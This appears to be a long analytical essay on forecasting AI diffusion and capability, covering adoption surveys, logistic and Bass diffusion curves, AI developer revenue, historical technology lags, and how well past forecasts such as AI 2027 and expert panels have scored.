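Whether insurers will routinely settle claims with AI depends on what companies do with the models they can buy, and adoption surveys measure that most directly. At the end of 2025, three well-run surveys put US adoption at about 18%, 41% and 78%. Allen (2026) compares the three in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, and finds that they measure different things.

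### Why the figures differ

The 18% is from the Census Bureau, which asks firms every two weeks whether they have recently used AI and counts each firm once. The 41% is from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks people whether they use generative AI at work. The 78% is from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which asks executives about their firms and weights each firm by its number of employees. In the Atlanta survey, an insurer with 20,000 employees counts 10,000 times as much as a two-person brokerage, even if only its marketing department uses AI.

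Weighting by employment changes the adoption rate because firms with 250 or more employees make up about 1% of US firms but employ 56% of the workforce. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use among these large firms in spring 2026 is 37%. If 18% of smaller firms use AI, the share of all firms that use it is also about 18%, because so few firms are large. But the share of employees who work at firms that use AI is 0.44 × 18 + 0.56 × 37, or about 29%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, calculated this share from the survey's own data and got 32%.

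Allen thinks sampling and the unit counted probably explain most of the differences. But the Census Bureau's reweighted 32% is still 46 points below the Atlanta figure, so something else must matter a lot. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI, and about a tenth of the Bureau's respondents say they don't know. Some respondents may also think the Bureau's survey still asks only about substantial use, because its earlier question was narrower.

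Measured adoption rates depend on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about AI used in "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some firms had answered no although they used AI for hiring or accounting. According to Allen, the new wording raised the figure by 47% for professional services and 159% for manufacturing, so no single correction factor can join the old series to the new one.

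Instead of surveying firms, Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, counts the share of its business customers that paid for an AI product during the month. Its customers aren't a representative sample of US firms, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that payment data miss free tools and AI built into other software. A payment also doesn't prove that anyone uses the product. The bank JPMorganChase separates small businesses that have ever paid for AI from those paying now. The "ever paid" share of a given group of firms can't fall, even if they all cancel.

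The most recent Census figures appear in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied. They agree with the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which gives 19.8% for answers collected up to 3 May. Kent Applied lists the same figure under 19 April because it dates each survey by the two weeks the answers describe. The latest Ramp figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), and the latest worker survey figures come from Brown's *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (2026).

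| What the figure counts | Late 2025 | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 18% | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) | Allen; Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | – | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | 40.5% (third quarter of 2026) | Allen; Brown |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI in the month | 46.6% | 56.8% (October 2026) | Ramp; Kharazian |
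| Workers whose firm uses AI anywhere | 78% | – | Allen |

In Britain, a government survey in early 2025 found that 16% of businesses used at least one AI technology, according to Technopolis Group, which helped to run it. In a separate survey by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the share using AI has almost tripled since late 2023, The Next Web reports. But by June 2026 the average number of AI technologies per business had hardly changed, and only 15% of businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS that more than half their staff used AI in their daily work.

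### How much the adopters use it

In nearly every survey that asks about both, more people have AI than rely on it. In the worker survey that gave 41%, only 12% had used generative AI every day of the previous week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have at least half of the people who do them using it.

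*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not affected sales per employee.

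Those answers are consistent with the hours of use. If AI lets an executive do three hours' work in an hour and a half, it saves 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. That gain is easy to miss in a firm's accounts, especially if the executive spends the saved time on something else. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity 1.4% higher and employment 0.7% lower on average. Those in the US expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. These forecast changes are much smaller than the sixfold or tenfold yearly changes earlier in the chain.

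The Census Bureau's question about jobs gave similar results. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in 95.7% of answers in the winter of 2025–26, firms said AI had not changed their total employment, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. A forecaster who predicted job losses from the adoption rate would have expected them to change.

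A forecast of insurance claims settled without human review should start from the share of firms that let AI finish the work. Brown cites a 2026 Wharton School survey in which two-thirds of departments said they used AI agents, but only 17% let an agent complete a task without a person approving each step. The Census Bureau's May 2026 figure of 33.9% for finance and insurance firms is a worse starting point because it includes insurers that used AI only to write an advertisement.

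### The false alarm of September 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo charted the Census data by firm size and described "a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies" (*AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*). Fortune (2025) reported that AI use among firms with more than 250 employees had dropped from a peak of 14% to 12%. Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, reported the decline alongside signs that the AI boom might be ending.

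The evidence for a decline was weak. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees gave about 440 of the roughly 20,000 answers to each survey in late 2025. At an adoption rate of 13%, the standard error of one survey is √(0.13 × 0.87 / 440), or 1.6 percentage points. Apollo averaged six surveys, which reduces the error to about 0.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has an error of up to 0.9 points. A two-point fall is a little more than twice that error. But the chart had lines for seven size groups, and the fall started from the highest point of one of them, so chance could have produced it more easily than this calculation implies.

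But in the same survey, adoption among all firms grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, and adoption in the financial sector more than doubled. A forecaster interested in insurers would have had no reason to expect a decline.

Two months later, the Census Bureau changed its question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) redrew Apollo's chart a year later, with a gap where the wording changed. Under the new question, about 30% of large firms used AI at the start of 2026 and 40.7% by early October. The jump from 12% to 30% is mostly due to the change of definition, but the later rise to 40.7% is growth and rules out a lasting decline. Nobody can now tell whether the dip in the summer of 2025 was real, because the old series ended soon afterwards.

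The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The overall rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Single dips keep appearing in these series. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no growth in November 2025 and raised the question of whether the bubble was popping, without yet concluding that it was. December then brought the largest monthly increase since April. In the third quarter of 2026, the adoption rate in the worker survey fell from 45.2% to 40.5%, and Brown has not found an explanation. Both the Census and Ramp figures rose that quarter. They count firms, so they can't rule out a drop in the number of workers using AI, but they are a good reason to wait for another reading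 before changing the trend line.

### A curve with an unknown ceiling

An adoption rate can't pass 100%, so forecasters usually fit the same logistic curve that describes benchmark scores. The economist Zvi Griliches introduced it to the study of new technologies in a 1957 paper on hybrid maize in the US. Griliches took the share of each region's maize land that farmers had planted with hybrid seed and fitted

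share = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the speed and t₀ is the date when the share reaches half of K. In Iowa r was about 1.02 a year. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes ln 81 / r years, which for Iowa is 4.3.

In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, offered a reason for the shape, using sales of household goods such as televisions. Some people buy a new product on their own initiative, and others because they see that people around them have it. If F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought, then

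new buyers per year = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

with p for initiative and q for imitation. When p is zero, the solution is a logistic curve with speed q. Few people buy at first because there is nobody to imitate, and few buy at the end because hardly anyone is left.

Both models need the ceiling, and early data say very little about it. Griliches found K by replotting the data with different ceilings until the points lay on a straight line. That worked because many regions had nearly stopped changing by the 1950s. The Census series under its second wording started at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and reached 24.6% on 4 October 2026, 0.88 years later. A curve with any ceiling above 24.6% can pass exactly through both points. With a ceiling of 100%, the calculation is

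r = [ln(0.246 / 0.754) − ln(0.173 / 0.827)] / 0.88 = 0.50 a year

and half of all firms use AI after another 1.12 / 0.50 = 2.2 years. For a lower ceiling, the forecaster first divides both shares by K.

| Ceiling (K) | Speed (r) | Fitted value for 3 May 2026 | Forecast for October 2027 | Half of firms use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 20.9% | 35% | End of 2028 |
| 70% | 0.57 | 20.9% | 34% | Mid-2029 |
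| 40% | 0.84 | 21.1% | 31% | Never |

The surveys in between don't help to choose among the three curves. At the beginning of May the curves are within 0.3 points of one another, while successive surveys sometimes differ by more than a point. The actual figure then was 19.5%, below all three curves, so adoption has sped up since the spring. Another year of data should distinguish a ceiling of 40% from one of 100%, but probably not a ceiling of 70% from one of 100%.

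Other evidence makes a 40% ceiling look too low. Adoption among large firms has already passed that level, and more than half of Ramp's customers pay for AI. The ceiling also depends on how adoption is defined. Almost every firm may eventually use some software that includes AI, but the share of insurers that let AI settle most claims could stop far lower if regulators require human review.

Joining series with different wordings causes a subtler error. The old Census question gave 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% two years later, so the speed, r, was also about 0.5. The change of wording nearly doubled the level but left the speed almost the same, which suggests that the speed is more reliable. A forecaster who ignored the break and fitted one curve from 3.7% in 2023 to 24.6% in 2026 would get a speed of 0.70 and predict that half of firms will use AI by May 2028, seven months too early.

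Firms' plans may predict AI adoption over the next six months better than any extrapolated trend. TechInformed describes a paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares planned with actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected adoption to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. Their later plans were much more accurate. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

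### What older technologies suggest

Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the nineteenth century. Their share reached just over half in the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations opened. Productivity growth in manufacturing then accelerated by about five percentage points, and David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to electrification.

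The delay came from the way factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but left the building as it was. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper single-storey buildings. Owners whose old factories were still sound had little reason to do that. An insurer that gives its claims handlers a chatbot has done something like replacing the steam engine. To settle claims automatically, it would have to rebuild its claims procedure.

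New firms have no old procedures to rebuild, and they seem to adopt AI faster. JPMorganChase finds that 10% of small businesses founded in 2025 were paying for AI within six months, a level that an older group took more than six years to reach. Much of this difference exists because the older firms opened before good AI products were available. Insurance is also hard to enter, because a new company needs capital and licences.

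Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption lags more broadly in a 2010 paper covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steam and motor ships but under 20 years for personal computers and mobile phones. The 45-year average measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, though forecasters sometimes quote it as the time AI will need to spread. That reading would suit people who expect slow diffusion, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, but chatbots reached most countries within months. David's four decades are a closer comparison because they cover the time between arrival and heavy use.

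The two histories in this section with a measured speed imply very different dates for insurance. Suppose that 2% (an invented figure) of large insurers now settle most claims without human review, and that the ceiling is 100%. Reaching half takes ln(0.98 / 0.02) / r, or 3.9 / r years. At the current US speed for any use of AI, that is nearly eight years, which gives 2034. At the speed of Iowa's maize farmers, it is under four years, which gives autumn 2030, just before the deadline in the question set earlier. Farmers could try hybrid seed on one field and see the result by autumn. Insurers can test AI on one type of claim almost as easily, but they answer to regulators and have older computer systems, so the later date seems more likely.

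### What revenue adds

Unlike survey results, revenue doesn't depend on how respondents understand "use", and it gives more weight to customers who use AI heavily. It is also harder to game than a benchmark, because a company can't train a model to make customers renew their contracts. Forecasters who underestimated the industry's 2025 revenue have another reason to follow it closely.

Eli Lifland, who helped write the timelines updates that tried forecasting from revenue, has raised objections about which company to use, how its revenue will grow and where to set the threshold. Each can move the forecast date by years. Suppose AI will be able to automate most office work once a developer earns $1 trillion a year (an invented threshold), and that the developer earns $50 billion now. The twentyfold increase would take 1.5 years at Anthropic's growth rate up to early 2026 (sevenfold a year)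 and 2.4 years at OpenAI's (3.4-fold). If the threshold is $200 billion instead, revenue growing at OpenAI's rate would reach it in 1.1 years.

The path of growth matters even more. Suppose revenue grows 3.4-fold in the first year and its logarithmic growth rate then halves every year. The total increase can never exceed 3.4², or 11.6-fold, so revenue levels off below $580 billion and the event never happens. A forecaster with only one year of data couldn't distinguish this path from steady exponential growth, just as forecasters can't yet tell from the Census data where adoption will level off.

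Revenue also comes from a small and unusual group of customers. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses supply 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers, and that most of them are technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital. In October 2026 the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Revenue could therefore rise tenfold because programmers ran more agents, even if companies in other industries, such as insurers, did not change how they work.

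### OpenAI's revenue in 2026

OpenAI's revenue figures for 2026 show how much can go wrong before a forecaster fits a trend line. In September, its annualized revenue was widely reported as $70 billion. Axios reported in October that the real figure was about $20 billion lower. Sources said someone had raised the figure to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a cloud company sells $100 of OpenAI's services and passes $20 on to OpenAI (invented amounts), OpenAI's revenue is $100 under one method and $20 under the other. Both methods are legitimate, but a forecaster has to use the same one throughout and convert one company's figures before comparing OpenAI with Anthropic.

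An error in the level alone does limited harm. Starting from $70 billion instead of $50 billion brings any threshold forward by ln 1.4 / ln 3.4 years, or a little over three months. Mixing the two methods within one series is far worse. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives growth of 50% between the second and third quarters, equivalent to a fivefold yearly rate. This implies about $33 billion in the second quarter if the third ended at $50 billion. Someone who compared that $33 billion with the reported $70 billion would have calculated that revenue was more than doubling each quarter, or growing about 19-fold a year.

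Revenue immediately fell short of even the fivefold annual rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no change in two months. At 50% growth a quarter, annualized revenue would have passed $65 billion by the end of November. The article also reports quarterly performance nearly 20% below OpenAI's own projections, even though OpenAI had far better data than any outside forecaster.

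Annualizing makes such surprises more likely. According to Landymore, OpenAI adds income from current subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, so one busy or quiet month can change the figure for the whole year. Landymore attributes the plateau to a disappointing reception for GPT-6.2 and to customers who haven't increased their spending, while OpenAI points to its growing advertising business. Two flat months provide about as much evidence of a lasting slowdown as Apollo's chart did, so a forecaster should widen the range of growth rates but keep the central estimate well above zero.

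Use can also grow fast while revenue stays flat. In Ramp's data for October, spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, while the average price of a million tokens across AI models fell by 21%. If OpenAI's customers saw the same fall in price, they bought about 29% more tokens than in September (1.021 / 0.79 = 1.29). Part of the fall probably came from customers moving to cheaper models, so the extra tokens may have been used for simpler work. Still, a forecaster who wants to know how much work AI does should track prices and token volumes separately.

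Ramp's new figures by department may eventually help with the insurance question more than any company's total, because they include customer service and support teams, whose work is closer to claims handling than programming is. Those teams' share of the classified spending rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. But spending is so concentrated that a few large customers could have caused most of that rise, and four months is too short a period to extrapolate to 2030.

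## Which trends have predicted real effects

Some forecasts based on these trends are now old enough to check. The earliest extrapolated the price of computing, and were more accurate about how powerful computers would become than about what people would do with them.

### Long-range forecasts from hardware

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to imitate the retina, scaled the figure up to the whole brain and got about 10¹³ operations a second. He then extrapolated the long growth in computing speed per dollar and projected that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

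The hardware in Moravec's forecast arrived early. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a supercomputer that performed 10¹³ FLOP per second and cost about $5 million. By 2017 a $699 graphics card had the same rated speed. But nobody could have trained the Virginia Tech machine to settle an insurance claim, because the methods didn't exist yet. Moravec's date for the robots is still more than ten years away, so only the hardware part of his forecast can be scored.

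In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the brain's computing power by about 2019. At the average price in late 2025, $1,000 of AI chips had a rated speed of 8.75 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, less than a hundredth of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI could still prove right even though the price trend behind it was wrong, because developers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on single models rather than waiting for brain-scale computing to cost $1,000.

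Kurzweil also predicted what everyday life would be like in 2019, including automated driving on nearly all roads. The researcher Stuart Armstrong split these predictions into 105 statements and asked volunteers to check them. The 34 who replied judged more than half of the statements clearly false. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were more accurate, with about as many right as wrong.

A 2002 study by Richard Albright covered a wider range of technologies. It assessed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to the steady fall in computing costs, which was already visible in 1967. That supports extrapolating a long, steady trend, although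 rapidly falling costs also lead to many new products, which makes a loosely worded forecast more likely to come true.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast eleven outcomes for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that 421 people took part. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If this group was biased, its forecasts were probably too high.

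| Question | Value at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
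| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though both deserve somewhat less credit than this suggests. OpenAI announced o3 around the time of the survey, and anyone who answered after the announcement knew the FrontierMath score had already risen from 2% to 24%. The RE-Bench result comes from a model tested on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher.

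The forecasting errors were 7 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 20 on Cybench, but they are about the same size in log-odds. SWE-bench scores rose from o3's result by about half as much as the median forecast implied, while Cybench scores rose by almost twice as much as implied. Some forecasters had expected SWE-bench to saturate quickly because developers were training for it. On Cybench, some based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked and didn't extrapolate earlier scores. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so might attract scrutiny.

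Forecasters answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median forecaster gave 60% to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three and dropped the fourth category, persuasion. Epoch AI attributes the low 30% mainly to many forecasters' doubts that models would give people with only basic training meaningful help in making such weapons. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, is (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3, or 0.26 for these three questions. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better. But three questions are very few, and OpenAI's rating is a company's judgment about its own models, not a measurement of harm.

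The error on revenue was the largest in practical terms. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct baseline. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had written that they were extrapolating growth of two or three times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated baseline explains about half of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth explains the rest.

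Survey respondents who were nearly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath expected about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The survey supports his claim about impressiveness better than his claim about usefulness, since revenue grew faster than even this optimistic group expected. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

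In January, the AI Futures Project opened a survey of forecasts for 2026, covering benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The forecasts can't be fully scored until the year is over.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. They included figures so that readers could check the scenario against events. The AI Futures Project grades these figures with a pace multiplier, in which 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. A simple way to calculate it is

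pace = time the scenario allowed for a given advance / time the advance actually took

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so progress was about a third as fast as predicted. If a quantity hasn't reached the predicted level yet, the forecaster can estimate the pace from the share of the predicted progress that has happened. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. The score rose 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

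In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A forecaster can convert this into dates by dividing the scenario's waiting times by 0.65. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. The adjusted range is 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The project then moved its own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly.

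The overall figure depends heavily on how the grader averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gave a pace of 75%, and their median was 84%. The project preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Suppose seven compute predictions have a pace of 100%, and eight others, two in each of four categories, have a pace of 50%. The average across predictions is then 73%, and the average across categories is 60%. The project's choice is reasonable for its purpose, since the project is more confident about how much compute there will be than about how capable a given amount will make a model.

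The measured pace also depends on the baseline. The AI Futures Project had published an incorrect graph of coding time horizons. Horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the line on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model that the graph was supposed to show. For uplift, the project later decided that its starting estimate was too high, because METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, wasn't out when it wrote the scenario. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025, so uplift could have grown as fast as predicted all year and still have been scored at a pace near zero.

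By August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them, and used 75% for their forecasts. Part of the increase since February may be because they had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor SWE-bench result. Their largest error was on how many people would name AI as a major issue. A reader pointed out that public attention doesn't change how fast models improve, and Lifland and colleagues conceded that they perhaps should have left this measure out. Leaving it out would have raised their estimate of the pace and made the forecast dates earlier.

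Uplift had been far behind the scenario's schedule but later appeared to be ahead of it. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate for Anthropic put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change must be real, since models improved a lot during the year. But the February grade was based on rough estimates of how much AI helped with research, while the November figure was based on how fast a capability index was rising, so comparing them doesn't show how much uplift grew in between.

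A pace below 1 also doesn't prove that Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast too early, because they chose 2027 as the single most likely year and their median dates were later.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On questions about three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts had given 24.6%.

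Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Forecasters also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. The underestimates of AI therefore don't come from a general tendency to expect too little of new technology.

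Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't clearly beat the rule. This is the best direct evidence here for extrapolation over judgment, though many questions were easy to get right by extending the trend because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

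The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel on AI since 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May round. The longest time horizon at 80% reliability was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's rate since 2019. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight by autumn 2027, but the experts' median date for eight hours at the same reliability was 2030, so they evidently expected a marked slowdown.

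In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several of the panel's forecasts along with his own. In August 2025, he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had correctly forecast the 40% at least seven months earlier, with less information. Who makes a forecast can evidently matter as much as which series they use.

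Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. He placed them about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, but models stayed on the faster one. He also treated all percentage-point gains as equal.

Long-range forecasts about mathematics were even further off. According to Todd, over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. No trend had a known level at which this would happen. FrontierMath scores were the closest guide, but Todd had expected a larger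 gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing original research.

The panel also underestimated use and revenue. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. In September, Anthropic alone had about $65 billion, and OpenAI had about $50 billion even after the correction to its widely reported figure. Extrapolating the 4.8-fold growth of 2025 would have given $98 billion for the end of September, closer to the actual $115 billion than the $90 billion superforecasters expected three months later. The comparison is rough because the 2025 total includes xAI and Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. Revenue can also flatten, as OpenAI's did that autumn. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for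 frontier developers by the end of the year is probably too high.

No panel's forecasts for the wider economy have been properly tested yet. Karger and colleagues report a median forecast of 2.5% growth, higher than the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts, but it can't be scored until 2030. Todd finds no large effects on output or employment so far, as most forecasters expected.

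AI capability is running ahead of that survey's schedule. In Karger and colleagues' description of moderate progress by 2030, AI can complete coding tasks that take a person five days. In November 2026, METR measured a horizon of about a work week at 50% reliability. The survey required AI to be as reliable as people, so the milestone may not have been fully met. But if capability arrives years early and growth still follows the economists' forecast, the delay between the two will be longer than the economists assumed.

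### The record by trend

All of this is weak evidence for choosing a trend. Apart from the hardware forecasts, most of the scored predictions covered only a year or two, and a method that works over one year may fail over ten. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had no consistent relation to people's views of long-term risk, so a good one-year record is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust.

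There are also fewer independent results than questions, because one strong model can raise the scores on every benchmark in the same month. If *n* results each have a correlation of ρ with every other, they contain about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. If we assume a correlation of 0.6, the five benchmark questions in the AI Digest survey count as about one and a half independent results.

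Many forecasters, including Todd and the AI Futures Project, also grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting partial hits as half, its predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would build and adopt, but only 38% on investment, where it made just four predictions. The report gives a reason for every grade, so readers can dispute it, but its authors still decide what counts as a partial hit.

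Subject to those limits, forecasters have done better when they extended a trend to predict its own future values than when they used it to predict something else, such as using chip prices to predict everyday life.

| Trend | What forecasters predicted well | Horizon | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | Moravec's dates for brain-scale hardware, which arrived early | 15–30 years | Kurzweil's price for 2019; most of Kurzweil's predictions about daily life |
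| Training compute and spending | Spending in *Biological Anchors*; most compute figures in *AI 2027* | 1–5 years | The probable pause in the largest training runs in 2025 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Nothing scored here | About 5 years | Efficiency tripled each year, while *Biological Anchors* assumed growth of about 30% |
| Benchmark scores | RE-Bench and FrontierMath in the AI Digest survey | 1 year | Cybench; the expert panel's FrontierMath forecasts; original mathematics |
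| Time horizon | Growth in 2025, on the corrected *AI 2027* trajectory | Under 1 year | Faster growth in 2026, including in Cotra's January forecast |
| Uplift | That it would grow | 1–2 years | Its starting level; its size in late 2026 |
| Adoption | Share of work tasks assisted by AI, slightly too low | Under 1 year | No long-range AI forecast scored yet |
| Revenue | OpenAI's revenue in 2025, in *AI 2027* | Under 1 year | Combined revenue in 2025, by half; Anthropic's growth in 2026 |
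| Output and employment | Little visible change so far | 1–2 years | Unknown until the forecasts for 2030 can be scored |

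## Combining trends that give different dates

In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project used the same model to forecast the same event. Their median dates were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and their 90th percentiles were 2030, 2050 and 2070. Forecasters who start from different trends can expect to disagree at least as much. They should check whether their dates are for the same event before combining them.

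### Whether the forecasts describe the same event

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027. The Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's November forecast of 2027 was for a different event, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's August median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028, so that forecast moved by at least a year, although comparing the two 2027 dates would suggest no change.

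"Timelines" can also refer to later events, such as the first impact on the physical world or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). Forecasts can also depend on different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has based its dates on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to impose a two-year delay could accept the project's whole model and still give a later date.

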